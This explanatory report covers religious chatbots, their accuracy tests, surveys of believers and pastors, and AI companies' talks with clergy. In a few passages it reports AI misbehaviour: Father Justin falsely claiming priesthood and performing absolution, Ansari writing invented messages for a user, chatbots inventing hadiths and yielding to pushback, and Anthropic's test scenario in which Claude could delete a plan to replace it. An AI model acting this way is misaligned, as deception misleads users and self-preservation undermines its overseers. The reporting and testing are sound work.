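Rebbe.io, an experimental chatbot that answers from the Torah, the Talmud, responsa and commentaries, has a similar difficulty. Danielle Sobkin, who tried it, wrote in J. Weekly that most digitized Jewish legal texts come from Ashkenazi rabbis, those of central and eastern European descent. A Jew from a Moroccan family could therefore receive a Polish rabbi's ruling without knowing it.

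Matthew Harvey Sanders thinks such choices give religious bodies a reason to have their own systems. His company, Longbeard, built Magisterium AI, which answers questions using Catholic Church documents. "Whoever owns a system decides what it will and won't say," he told the Catholic news site Crux, which Longbeard has long sponsored (Shiner, 2026, *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*).

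### How a chatbot answers from approved texts

A general chatbot that does not search for sources answers religious questions from patterns in its training data. It can invent a hadith, a saying of the Prophet, because a plausible one may be a likely continuation of the conversation. *Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mid-2025 ChatGPT was telling users that washing the knees was a preferred part of the ablution before prayer. No Quranic verse, hadith or school of Islamic law mentions this.

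Developers can reduce the problem by giving the model a searchable library and telling it to answer from what it finds there. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Suppose a man asks Ansari whether an anaesthetic at the dentist will break his fast:

1. The software sends his question to a general-purpose model, currently Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, with a list of four searches the model can request. These cover the Quran, hadith collections, an encyclopedia of Islamic law of about 18,000 pages, and an encyclopedia of Quranic commentary.
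2. The model either answers or requests a search. Here it would probably look in the legal encyclopedia for injections and fasting.
3. The software runs the search and returns the passages it finds, with details such as the verse or hadith number.
4. The model reads them and may search again, up to ten times, after which it has to answer with what it has.
5. It writes a reply with citations, so the man can look up the passages himself.

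Ansari's developers also write a system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. They instruct the model to cite scripture only from search results and never to attribute a ruling to a scholar without a source. They publish the prompt, so a mufti can read its rules and object to any of them.

Even with retrieval, the language model still chooses the search terms, reads the results and writes the reply. It may answer without citing anything. About 65% of Ansari's answers cite primary sources, though some of the rest are probably replies to messages such as greetings. The model may also find a genuine text and misapply it.

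*JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026) describes a user who wanted to reconcile two estranged brothers by making up affectionate remarks from each and passing them on to the other. The chatbot Ansari found a hadith that permits a kindly untruth to make peace, told the user that the plan was "highly praised" and wrote the false messages. The AI models that judged the test gave this response the lowest score. Some scholars might disagree with that score, because the hadith compilation behind the test has a chapter on permissible lies, and jurists dispute whether the permission covers outright invention or only ambiguous wording.

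Other questions require calculation as well as religious texts. If a Sunni man dies leaving a wife, one daughter and a brother, the wife receives an eighth of the estate, the daughter half and the brother the remaining three-eighths. A model could quote the right Quranic verses and still get the shares wrong. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) describes a system that uses fixed calculators for such questions and checks quotations from the Quran word for word.

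In a more mundane error, Ansari has given users the previous year's dates for Ramadan, because language models often get the current year wrong.

### What tests of accuracy have found

Aqib Jan compared AI-generated and human fatwas using 14 published rulings on yoga. In June 2025 he asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, one plain question about each ruling, such as what the preacher Zakir Naik says about yoga. He marked six replies right and eight wrong, and all eight wrong replies were more permissive than the published rulings.

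In several cases ChatGPT missed a ruling on the scholar's or institution's own website and guessed that yoga would be allowed. For a Zambian institute, it cited a fatwa on cupping as a fertility treatment. It linked to the correct video by the preacher Assim al-Hakeem but reported the opposite of what he says in it.

Jan's count is probably too harsh. He marked ChatGPT wrong for saying that IslamWeb, a Qatari site, permits yoga without its spiritual elements, although he wrote in his own summary that such yoga may be permissible but is not recommended. His summaries of the Egyptian and Malaysian rulings leave similar room for ChatGPT's answers. If those three answers are counted as right, ChatGPT scored nine out of 14. In each of the five clear mistakes, it reported a complete prohibition as permission. Access to a library of the rulings would probably have prevented four of these mistakes,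 but not the one about al-Hakeem, where ChatGPT already had the source.

The test was also limited to one subject and a model that OpenAI has since replaced, and Jan warns against applying his results to later models. It measured whether ChatGPT could report other people's rulings, which is easier than giving a sound ruling of its own.

Larger tests use standard sets of questions. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 10,013 multiple-choice questions about the Quran, hadith and Islamic law. Average scores ranged from 39.8% to 93.8%, and models built for Arabic did worse than the leading general models. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) tests knowledge of Islamic law and reasoning about it across several schools. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the score by more than one percentage point for only two of nine models. Models that accepted false premises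 in a question also tended to reason worse overall.

Ansari has since taken both tests, and its results show where a library of approved texts helps:

| Measure | Ansari | GPT-5, without Ansari's library |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 94.2% | 89.9% |
| Legal questions answered correctly | 64.5% | 67.7% |
| Legal answers with invented content | 21.4% | 21.3% |
| False premises challenged in legal questions | 96.1% | 82.4% |

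Ansari did better at recalling facts and resisting a misleading question, but on legal questions it invented material as often as GPT-5, even though its developers designed it to prevent this. Kadous and colleagues found no invented material when people rated its answers to 34 questions during Ramadan, but that sample was far smaller. The legal test's creators ran it on Ansari themselves, which makes its result more reliable than the developers' own check.

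A specialised chatbot can also do worse than a general one. Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, had AI systems grade answers to prompts from Islamic blogs. GPT-4o scored 3.93 for accuracy, Ansari scored 3.68, and Fanar, a model designed for Arabic and Islamic use, scored 2.76.

Multiple-choice questions also let a model guess. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) therefore introduces 3,810 open-ended questions that also test whether a model declines to answer when it does not know. A mufti may care more about this than about the model's average score.

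Kadous and Olsen tried to measure whether advice leaves a believer better off. They wrote 140 everyday dilemmas, had eight AI systems respond to each, and then had the imaginary user push back. Two AI judges scored each reply from −1, for harmful company, to +1, for counsel in the manner of the Prophet. When the systems weren't told that the user was Muslim, Ansari scored 0.48 after the pushback. The Gemini model it runs on scored −0.26 without Ansari's library and instructions. But when Gemini was given one page of advice on being a good companion, it scored 0.70, slightly above Ansari with the same page.

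Most of Ansari's advantage on these dilemmas therefore seems to come from its instructions. Every system gave way somewhat when users pushed back, and most when they insisted or made a personal appeal. Adding an instruction not to retract sound advice because someone is hurt or insistent raised Ansari's score to 0.84. This is encouraging for clergy who worry about flattery, but Kadous built both Ansari and the test, the two judges gave the same score only 66% of the time, and no panel of Islamic scholars has yet reviewed the dilemmas.

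Religious chatbots outside Islam have had much less public testing. Sanders wants the Vatican to help create a Catholic benchmark through its AI commission, which brings together seven Vatican bodies and which Pope Leo XIV approved in May 2026. A high score would help Sanders sell his products, but the benchmark would also let outsiders check whether Magisterium AI is more faithful to Church teaching than an ordinary chatbot.

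### A tool, a priest or a god

Two chatbots that draw on the same texts can claim very different authority, depending on whom the user seems to be talking to.

| System | Where its answers come from | Whom or what the user meets |
|---|---|---|
| Magisterium AI | Catholic Church documents | An assistant |
| BuddhaBot Plus | Early Buddhist scriptures | An assistant that quotes scripture and explains it |
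| Dicta's model | Rabbinic literature | Software that writes like a rabbi |
| Manara | A stored database | A robot in Mecca's Grand Mosque |
| Digital Deepak | Deepak Chopra's talks and writings | A digital Chopra |
| GitaGPT | The Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture | Avatars of the god Krishna |

Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Catholic teaching, ran into problems in April 2024 when it presented a chatbot as a priest. Father Justin, an animated AI character in a priest's collar, told users that it was a real priest and went through the words of absolution with one of them. It also said that a baby could be baptised in Gatorade, although Catholic teaching requires water. Within days Catholic Answers removed the collar and presented the character as Justin, a lay theologian.

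The software could have made the mistake about baptism even if it had not been presented as a priest. The absolution error depended on that presentation, because only a priest can absolve and nobody would have sought absolution from a search engine. The new presentation removed the false claim to be a priest but did not make the answers more accurate.

Vikas Sahu, who created GitaGPT and offers it free, claims much more for his chatbot than Catholic Answers did for Father Justin. He trusts its advice because he believes it rests on the word of God. "How could Krishna steer anyone wrong?" he asked Bharath. But a language model writes the avatar's answers, and those answers depend on how the scripture is interpreted. In the Gita, Krishna urges the warrior Arjuna to fight a battle against his own relatives. Gandhi and others read this as an allegory of a struggle within the self. A chatbot that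 applied the passage literally could give dangerous advice to a man feuding with his brother.

The American company Proto Hologram is helping Jaggi Vasudev, the guru known as Sadhguru, turn his AI version into a three-dimensional avatar that appears in a display box and talks with devotees in several languages. In March 2026, people at a festival took selfies with a hologram of him. Unlike Krishna's avatar, this one represents a living man, who can correct its mistakes and whom followers can blame if he does not.

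Other developers keep scripture separate from AI-generated text. Researchers at Kyoto University built the first BuddhaBot in 2021 to reply with sentences from early Buddhist scripture. BuddhaBot Plus, the version that monks and nuns in Bhutan have tried, adds an explanation written by an OpenAI model. Readers can tell which words are scripture, but they may still rely on a bad explanation.

A chatbot's style can also suggest authority, even without an avatar. Avraham noted that Dicta's model writes its rulings in fine rabbinic Aramaic, which a reader could mistake for learning. Avraham's website now offers a chatbot based on his writings, which fits his view that an argument matters more than who makes it.

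### When the software sends people to a human

Saudi authorities introduced the Manara robot during Ramadan in 2025. According to Middle East AI News, it answers in several languages from a stored database and has a video link to senior clerics for complex questions that the database does not cover. Dubai's defunct Virtual Ifta was more limited, since it answered only a fixed set of common questions by chat. Limits like these make invented rulings unlikely but leave many questions unanswered.

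Ansari can discuss almost anything, so its developers have to describe in advance the situations in which it should direct someone elsewhere. If a user is in a mental-health crisis, they instruct it to give helpline numbers first, respond warmly and encourage the person to contact a local imam or community. They added this rule because a small share of users wrote to Ansari in grief, anxiety or crisis.

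Advice to consult a human may have little effect once the user already has an answer. Sobkin asked Rebbe.io whether she could walk through a hallway with motion-sensor lights on the Sabbath, when Jewish law restricts switching on lights. It offered four possible routes to permission, the last of which was to ask her local Orthodox rabbi. The question had come from a friend, who had received a similar answer. When Sobkin asked her the next day whether she had checked with a rabbi, the friend said she had not and that "the AI answer was good enough."

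One conversation cannot show how many users don't consult a rabbi. It does suggest that a chatbot gives users more reason to call someone if it asks about their circumstances before answering and declines to rule when the answer depends on them.

FatwaPro, the app that Egypt's Dar al-Ifta offers to Muslims abroad, may not be a chatbot. Dar al-Ifta launched it in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. In Dar al-Ifta's *E-Fatwa in the AI Age*, the researcher Heba Salah mentions "leveraging AI, data analysis, and digital media", but she describes muftis answering the questions and the app helping them spot recurring themes. She gives no example of software writing a fatwa.

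By mid-2025 FatwaPro had handled 6,740 fatwas, including 3,470 in 2024, or nine to ten a day. More than 60% of recent questions were about family matters. Ansari replies without a mufti and averages about 290 conversations a day. A conversation with Ansari is not equivalent to a fatwa, but the difference in volume helps explain why an institution with a limited number of muftis would want to automate.

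### Warning against AI counsel while supplying it

Critics could accuse religious institutions of condemning AI counsel while offering it themselves. In July 2026 Dar al-Ifta repeated that Muslims may not rely on AI applications for fatwas and may use them only for research, the newspaper El Watan reported. In October Dar al-Ifta announced Haseen, an AI platform that holds 10 million fatwas, according to Shorouk News. The newspaper Youm7 reported on 23 October that the official launch would follow within two days, but a column in Vetogate on 26 November still described the Haseen app as being prepared for launch.

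The charge does not fit FatwaPro if muftis write its answers, but Haseen is harder to defend. Nazir Ayyad, the Grand Mufti, has objected to AI fatwas partly because the software mixes reliable and unreliable sources. Haseen could meet that objection, since Ayyad says it turns Dar al-Ifta's own scholarship into a digital reference, as Youm7 reported. But Ayyad also objects that only a qualified person can judge a questioner's circumstances, and better sources do not solve that problem.

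Ayyad seems to recognise this. In November he said that Haseen was no substitute for scholars and that a fatwa requires an understanding of the questioner's situation, according to Youm7. But Hisham Rabie writes in his Vetogate column that the app's purpose is to answer the public's questions about fatwas. Whether Dar al-Ifta contradicts itself will depend on which questions Haseen answers. A traveller who asks whether he may shorten his prayers mostly needs a general rule. If Haseen also told a woman whether her husband's angry words had ended their marriage, Dar al-Ifta would be providing what its own ruling forbids.

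A search of its archive could also return a ruling that was sound decades ago but that no mufti would give today. Each fatwa answered a particular person at a particular time, and Ayyad himself teaches that some rulings change with custom.

Sanders offers the best defence of building such tools. "Banning these tools doesn't stop people using them," he told Crux, and he thinks a ban only pushes users towards accounts that nobody in the Church can see or influence. He also names false affection as one of the main dangers of AI for the Church, a concern close to Pope Leo's. Sanders's company, not the Vatican, owns Magisterium AI, so it would be unfair to accuse Leo of selling what he warns against.

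This defence is strongest where people would otherwise use a worse chatbot. It is weaker where an official name persuades someone to rely on the software alone, since a Muslim who would double-check an answer from ChatGPT may see no need to check one from Dar al-Ifta.

Institutions also have a cheaper option. Kadous and Olsen offer a page of advice for Muslims to paste into an ordinary chatbot, which gives most of the benefit of a specialised one. A church or fatwa council could write its own page, have its scholars review it, and include an instruction to refer personal cases to a human.

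## Do believers follow the guidance?

A believer may hear of guidance on chatbots, agree with it, be taught it by someone in her own congregation, and act on it, but these don't always go together. Most American Catholics have heard that their church forbids artificial contraception, yet surveys have long shown that most reject the rule. With chatbots, by contrast, many believers share their leaders' worries without having heard any guidance, so a poll showing that churchgoers are uneasy about AI is weak evidence that a pope or a Baptist ethicist influenced them.

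### Hearing about it

*Magnifica Humanitas* reached people who don't normally read encyclicals. A Catholic woman posted a video of herself and a friend drinking margaritas while studying printed pages of it, and the video passed three million views on Instagram, according to WYMG, an American radio station. But people can watch the video, or like the pope, without learning what he thinks of chatbot friends.

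Sermons reach believers more regularly. *What Political Issues Do Americans Hear About in Church?* (Alper, 2026) reports on an April 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 1,391 Americans who attend services at least monthly. Two-thirds had heard their clergy speak out on at least one of seven political and social subjects in the past few months. AI was not one of the subjects, and Pew finished the survey six weeks before the encyclical appeared.

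The answers still give an idea of how much church teaching reaches churchgoers. Only half of the Catholics had recently heard their clergy speak about abortion, on which the bishops have campaigned for decades. In the large Christian groups other than white evangelicals, about a quarter of attenders had heard clergy speak about the environment, the subject of a 2015 papal encyclical. If priests preach on Leo's encyclical about as often, most Catholics at Mass will go months without hearing a priest mention chatbots.

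### Agreement that came first

Lifeway Research, the Southern Baptist publisher's polling arm, conducted an online survey of 1,200 American Protestants who attend services at least monthly from 2 to 7 September 2025. In its report, *Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 61% agreed with the statement "I am concerned about AI's influence on Christianity", 28% disagreed and 11% were unsure. Concern was more common among churchgoers with evangelical beliefs (67%) than among those without (55%).

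The statement doesn't mention friendship or advice, so a churchgoer could agree with it while thinking of fake sermons on YouTube. It also came too early to show the influence of the Brentwood Statement, whose drafters met seven months later.

ACS Technologies, which sells church management software, surveyed 1,500 Americans in March 2026, about 315 of them Catholic. The Catholics liked AI that helped parish staff with communication and paperwork, and liked it less when it seemed to replace relationships, according to Ignitum Today's *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026). Their views are close to Leo's position, but this evidence has a similar limit. They answered two months before he published it, so the survey can't show whether they follow his guidance. ACS also has a commercial interest in finding that Catholics welcome AI in the parish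 office.

The same survey found that respondents as a whole thought AI less likely to lie than politicians, lawyers, news anchors or social media influencers. This is less encouraging for Leo, who warns that AI's answers seem more objective than they are.

Jason Husser, who directs the Elon University Poll, said that parts of the encyclical resonate with "many, but far from all, American adults", the Weirton Daily Times (2026) reported. He pointed to an April 2026 poll in North Carolina that showed strong support for teaching pupils communication and empathy, and for limiting AI in schools. A majority also wanted pupils to learn about AI's benefits.

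Many Americans with no particular religious guidance also want to keep AI out of religion. In a 2025 Pew survey of about 5,000 adults, 73% said AI should play no part in advising people about belief in God (Church Times, *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul*, 2025). Religious leaders who warn against AI counsel are therefore often telling people what they already believe, which makes the warnings easier to accept but their effect hard to detect.

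### What pastors are ready to teach

Barna, an American firm that studies Christian belief and practice, surveyed 1,514 adults online in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors the following month. A third of practising Christians wanted their pastor's guidance on AI, but only 12% of pastors felt comfortable teaching about it, according to Barna's *Insights on Tech, Media and Faith in 2026* (2026). Barna usually counts people as practising Christians if they call their faith very important and have been to church in the past month. Daniel Copeland, its vice president of research, said practising Christians' views on AI "remain largely uninformed by their pastor".

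The 12% figure measures how comfortable pastors feel teaching on the subject, so it doesn't show how many have done so. With 442 pastors surveyed, chance could move the figure by about three percentage points either way. Gloo, Barna's partner in the research, supplies technology to churches and publicised the gap between what members want and what pastors offer.

Demand for teaching on AI is also modest. When Lifeway asked its churchgoers whether they would value a sermon on applying biblical principles to AI, 42% agreed and 43% disagreed. About half of those under 50 wanted one, compared with a third of those aged 65 and over, so a pastor with an elderly congregation might reasonably see little demand.

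Pastors also use AI less in everyday life than the people they would be teaching. Barna found that 16% of pastors use it often in their personal lives, while 44% of practising Christians use it often or very often. Copeland advises pastors to keep doing what they already do well, such as teaching people to read scripture and building real relationships, and doesn't think they need to become AI experts. For instance, a pastor could follow the Southern Baptist researchers' advice about a lonely teenager without having used a companion app.

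In their own work, most pastors do use AI, though estimates vary:

- Only 13% told Barna that they didn't use it at all. Half used it for brainstorming, and 24% wrote or edited sermons with its help (Barna's *New Research*).
- In Lifeway Research's *Pastors’ Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,003 senior pastors in September 2025, 10% were regular users and 32% were experimenting. Another 38% were avoiding or ignoring it.

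Lifeway drew its pastors at random from a list of Protestant churches, while Barna surveyed pastors online, where people comfortable with technology may be easier to reach. Barna also asked about particular tasks, which may have reminded pastors of uses they would otherwise have forgotten.

Most pastors Lifeway surveyed were already concerned about disclosure before the Brentwood Statement's drafters told pastors to be open about their use of AI. When Lifeway offered them six possible problems with AI in ministry, 62% worried that people who use it don't disclose it, according to The Baptist Paper's *Pastors, churchgoers hold mixed view of AI and its use* (2026). A smaller share, 55%, were concerned that God has always shared his word through people and that AI isn't a person, which is closer to the Statement's theological argument. Lifeway did not ask how many of the pastors who used AI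 had told their congregations.

Only 5% of pastors rejected using AI for Bible passages whose meaning Christians dispute, according to a 2026 Barna survey reported in Religion Unplugged's *Most Pastors Wary Of AI To Interpret Scripture, But Still Use Technology*. Most, 60%, wanted it to explain all the major interpretations without choosing one.

### What believers do

About a third of practising Christians told Barna that they had asked AI for spiritual guidance or help with the Bible in the past month. A similar share, 34%, agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's, while 60% disagreed. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) compares their views with those of pastors:

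| | Practising Christians | Protestant pastors |
|---|---|---|
| Would trust AI's advice on growing spiritually | 48% | 12% |
| Would trust AI's advice on building meaningful relationships | 53% | 8% |
| Worry about AI misinterpreting scripture | 83% | 94% |
| Worry about AI acting as a replacement for God | 65% | 79% |
| Worry about AI replacing pastors or spiritual leaders | 72% | 63% |

Practising Christians are more worried than pastors that AI will replace pastors, yet they are over six times as likely as pastors to trust its advice on relationships. Some of them must hold both views. A woman could fear what chatbots will do to her church and still ask one how to make up with her daughter. Stronger warnings may achieve little with people like her, since they already agree.

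Religious people may even be more inclined than others to consult chatbots on moral questions. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people who reported stronger belief or more religious involvement were more likely to see chatbots as having moral authority and asked them for moral guidance more often. The pattern held after the researchers allowed for the possibility that religious people simply seek more moral advice from everyone. David DeSteno, one of the researchers, describes the results in *People of faith are finding a new moral guide in AI* (2026).

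DeSteno says the reason is unclear. Heavier use of AI in general may be part of it, since Barna found that practising Christians use AI more than other Americans. DeSteno sees chatbots as a threat to the authority of religious bodies.

However, asking a chatbot about faith doesn't in itself break most of the guidance. Leo XIV does not forbid it, and the Grand Mufti of Egypt thinks it can help people prepare a question for a scholar. These leaders oppose letting a chatbot's answer replace a person's. Barna's question about the past month would not distinguish a man who looked up a psalm from one who had stopped speaking to his priest. A count of users would also miss emotional dependency. *As people turn to AI for spiritual guidance* (Barone, 2026), written for the National Catholic Reporter, reports that experts fear such dependency as people take questions about grief and the meaning of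 life to AI.

U.S. Catholic magazine came closer to asking about substitution when it invited readers to respond to an essay on chatbots as spiritual advisers. *Should you heed AI’s spiritual advice?* (Hunter, 2026) reports that 38% of respondents had asked a chatbot about faith or spirituality. When asked if they would be comfortable telling a chatbot something they wouldn't tell a priest, pastor or mentor, 16% said they would and 72% said they would not. These readers chose to answer, so the percentages don't represent Catholics in general.

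A quarter of the readers also agreed that using AI for spiritual questions had made them more likely to read the Bible or other spiritual books. That would be about two-thirds of those who had used a chatbot, if the same readers answered each question and only users agreed. The chatbot may have led them back to religious texts, as many clergy hope it will. The essay's author, a 17-year-old who helps lead a parish youth group, fears the opposite for his generation. He writes that a chatbot never seems irritable or busy, and that young people are in danger of "mistaking the doorway for the room".

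In South Korea, the recruitment site Catch asked 1,110 Generation Z job-seekers more directly whom they turn to, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). About 70% had confided a worry or private feelings to generative AI, and 76% of those had acted on its advice. Some 31% said they turn first to friends when they have a problem, 26% to AI, 18% to family, 13% to a partner, 5% to mentors and 4% to professional counsellors.

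Clergy were not listed separately, so at most they were among the mentors or the remaining 3%. The sample covered young jobseekers regardless of religion, so it doesn't show what Korean Buddhists or Christians do. But it suggests that the Jogye Order, which has written precepts for robots, would find a large audience for advice to the people who use them.

### How to find out whether teaching works

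These surveys cannot show whether guidance changes how people use chatbots, because each questioned people at a single point in time and most took place before the main statements of 2026. Whether teaching changes behaviour is nonetheless one of the easier things to test. A scholar quoted by the Catholic University of America welcomed the encyclical's "careful claims which are testable", though he thought survey data could not capture its deepest concerns.

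Researchers could recruit congregations willing to teach a short course on AI companionship and counsel, and choose half at random to start in the spring. The others would teach it a year later. Members of all the congregations would answer the same questions before the spring course, just after it and six months later. This raises fewer ethical problems than assigning lonely children to an AI companion, because every congregation eventually gets the course.

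The comparison group matters because chatbot use is rising anyway. Suppose 26% of members turn first to a chatbot with a personal problem, as in the Korean survey. Six months later, the share is 28% in the congregations that took the course and 34% in those still waiting to take it. A pastor who looked only at his own church would think the course had failed, even though the share would have been six points higher without it.

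Such a study would need many congregations, because people who share a pastor and friends tend to answer alike. If which church people belonged to explained just 2% of the variation in answers, 50 members of one church would give about as much information as 25 unconnected people. To have an 80% chance of detecting that six-point difference, researchers would need about 930 unconnected people in each half of the study, or roughly 37 churches with 50 respondents each, for a total of about 74 churches and 3,700 people.

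Members who have just taken the course would also know which answers their pastor hopes for, and might report less chatbot use without having changed anything. An outside team could reduce this problem by running the survey anonymously and asking volunteers to share their phones' records of time spent in each app. The researchers should also measure loneliness and time spent with other people, because following the guidance could leave some members worse off, such as a housebound widow who deletes her companion app and gets no visits from the church.

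Two cheaper methods would give weaker evidence. Barna could repeat its November 2025 questions and see whether Catholics' answers had changed more than Protestants' since the encyclical. But Leo addressed all Christians, and many Protestants will have heard of the encyclical, so the comparison would probably understate its effect. Dar al-Ifta could ask everyone who uses its FatwaPro app whether they had already put their question to a chatbot, and see whether the share who had fell after it publicised its ruling. That would miss Muslims who were satisfied with the chatbot's answer and never contacted a mufti.

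## Have AI companies changed their models in response?

Religious leaders have taken their case to AI companies because retraining a model changes what every user hears, while a pastor who persuades his congregation reaches only a few hundred people. Since late 2025, some companies have also sought out religious leaders. At least one experiment at Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot Claude, grew out of these conversations. But the clearest changes to what companies write about emotional dependence came before the main meetings, so the meetings cannot have caused them.

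### Six years of meetings

Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020 with the Pontifical Academy for Life, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government. They agreed on six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The Call deals with AI in general, and a signatory that ignores it faces no penalty. According to *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026), Microsoft has since been the most active of the older technology companies in religious outreach, and Meta, Google and Amazon have also met with the Vatican.

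In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah, who leads the team studying what happens inside Claude, began contacting religious thinkers of different faiths. Many had to sign agreements not to reveal the company's unpublished research, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), which republished a New York Times investigation.

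In late March 2026, about 15 Christians from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business spent two days at Anthropic's headquarters. Four of them described the meeting to The Washington Post, whose report Beliefnet (2026) republished. They discussed how Claude should respond to people who are grieving or at risk of harming themselves, whether Claude could be a "child of God", and what attitude it should take to being shut off. According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, participants said the aim was to help refine Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the character and values Anthropic trains the model to have.

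A wider group came in April for a two-day seminar on "Claude's moral formation". The business news site Quartz lists nine traditions, including Islam, Judaism, Taoism and African indigenous religion, and Scientific American also mentions Greek Orthodox participants.

OpenAI and Anthropic attended the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York on 30 April. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities organised it, and the Sikh Coalition, the Baha'i International Community, the Hindu Temple Society of North America and the Latter-day Saints sent representatives, according to the Canadian news site CP24. Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who later went into British politics, chairs the project and wants it to produce a "set of norms or principles" that companies will abide by.

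Shields has written that AI systems are becoming "counselor, companion, confessor". The organisers planned further roundtables in cities including Paris, Singapore, Nairobi and Bengaluru, and a closing summit in Abu Dhabi. The covenant would be voluntary and have no legal authority. Agreeing on its contents may also be hard. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who took part, said religious communities "see priorities differently".

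Olah then spoke at the Vatican on 25 May, when Pope Leo XIV presented his encyclical. He said that every leading AI lab, including his own, works under commercial and other pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing (Olah 2026, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*). He asked for critics outside the labs, "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". He raised three subjects with the Church: how the world's poor will share in the gains from AI, what human flourishing should look like, and what AI models are. He did not include dependence on chatbots, though he mentioned parents who worry about their children's minds.

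Before attending, Olah saw an advance copy of the encyclical and proposed withdrawing because of its treatment of AI consciousness, according to Hale (2026), in *NYT*, a Catholic commentator's account of the Times investigation. Two participants told the newspaper that he and his team then privately urged the pope's advisers to take the possibility of AI consciousness seriously. Leo kept his statement that AI systems do not undergo experiences.

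Contacts have continued since. In September the US Catholic bishops formed a task force on AI and met technology leaders (Christian, 2026, *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns, meet with tech leaders*). On 29 October San Francisco pastors, rabbis and ministers discussed AI at the University of San Francisco, in a meeting closed to the press (Pho, 2026, *Closed-door meetings and chatbot sermons*).

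### A reminder in the middle of a task

Anthropic wrote in May, in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, that it had talked with clergy, philosophers and other thinkers from more than 15 religious and cultural groups. It hoped these talks might inform the content of Claude's constitution, the values it trains Claude to have and the behaviour it tests for. It described one concrete result of the talks.

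In a session with scholars who study neuroscience and the formation of character, the conversation kept returning to mentors, who can serve as a kind of external conscience for someone under pressure to act against their own values. Anthropic's researchers wondered whether something similar would help a model, so they gave Claude a tool it could call in the middle of a task to get a brief reminder of its own ethical commitments.

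Claude tended to call the tool just before taking an action with serious consequences, and often noted that it had a conflict of interest. For example, if Claude were sorting a company's files and found a plan to replace it with another model, it would have a conflict of interest if it could also delete the plan. A reminder at that moment might keep it to the task it was given. Claude misbehaved markedly less often on several of Anthropic's internal tests when it had the tool.

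Anthropic published no figures with this account, so outsiders could not judge how large an improvement "markedly" meant. Its researchers also acknowledged that they did not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect. They could separate the two by giving some copies of the model a tool that returns a blank message. If those copies improved just as much, the reminder's ethical content would add nothing to the effect of the pause.

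The experiment is the best evidence that these conversations have affected how a company works on its model. It is weaker evidence of religious influence, because the idea came from a session on neuroscience and character, and Anthropic did not credit a particular faith. The company also changed the idea when turning it into software. A mentor is another person, who may see something you missed or tell you that your principles are wrong, while the tool only repeated commitments Claude already had. Many clergy would say the tool leaves out the other person, whom they consider the essential part of having a mentor.

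Anthropic also did not report whether the tool helps with the problems that concern clergy most. A lonely man who talks to Claude every night may never reach an obvious moment of decision in the conversation, when Claude would call up a reminder. Tests of chatbots' social behavior give some reason for doubt, because models still commonly imply that they can replace human relationships or fail to make clear that they are AI. Newer models from the leading companies generally do better, although some model families have become worse at avoiding deliberately humanlike speech. Giving models more time to reason before they reply has not reduced these failures.

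### What the companies wrote about dependence

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents about how their models should behave, so outsiders can compare the versions. OpenAI calls its document, the Model Spec, its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Some of its rules are fixed, while others are defaults that users or app developers can change. The table sets the passages most relevant to companionship alongside the meetings.

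| Date | Document | What the company asked of its model | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic's first constitution for Claude | Prefer the response least intended to build a relationship with the user | Two years before Anthropic's outreach |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's Model Spec | No separate section on emotional reliance | A year before the New York roundtable |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's Model Spec | Avoid language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant | Six months before the roundtable |
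| January 2026 | Anthropic's new constitution | Give emotional support, and care whether the person has other support | After Anthropic's first contacts, two months before the meeting with Christian leaders |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's Model Spec | Strengthen people's ability to choose and act for themselves | Six months after the roundtable |

Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of separate principles, and the one about relationships was close to what many clergy now ask for. The company replaced the list on 21 January 2026. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, by Mor, Abend and colleagues, describes the replacement as an 84-page document, written primarily for Claude, in which Anthropic explains the reasons for its values.

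Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) no longer tells the model to keep its distance. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it, as long as it shows that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. It should not flatter people or encourage them to depend on it when this isn't in their real interest. Anthropic's test is whether the person, on reflection, would endorse relying on Claude. The test would allow a widow's evening conversations with Claude if she is glad of them, but not a student's reliance on it if he realises that he has stopped calling his friends and wishes he hadn't.

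Anthropic also explained why it had become wary of rigid rules. According to the AI news site The Decoder, the company thinks that a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when this doesn't help the user, may learn to protect itself rather than the person it is talking to. Religious bodies, by contrast, usually want AI to refer serious personal matters to a human being by default.

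Anthropic's condition about other sources of support resembles the Vatican's view, published a year earlier, that AI does good when it helps people connect and harm when it replaces those connections. Religious influence is possible, since Anthropic sought comments on the constitution's values from people of different traditions while writing it, and CP24 reports that many religious and ethics leaders helped. But a good therapist or a sensible friend would give the same advice, and Anthropic has not said who suggested which passage. The March meeting came too late to affect the January text, and the company does not appear to have published a revised constitution since.

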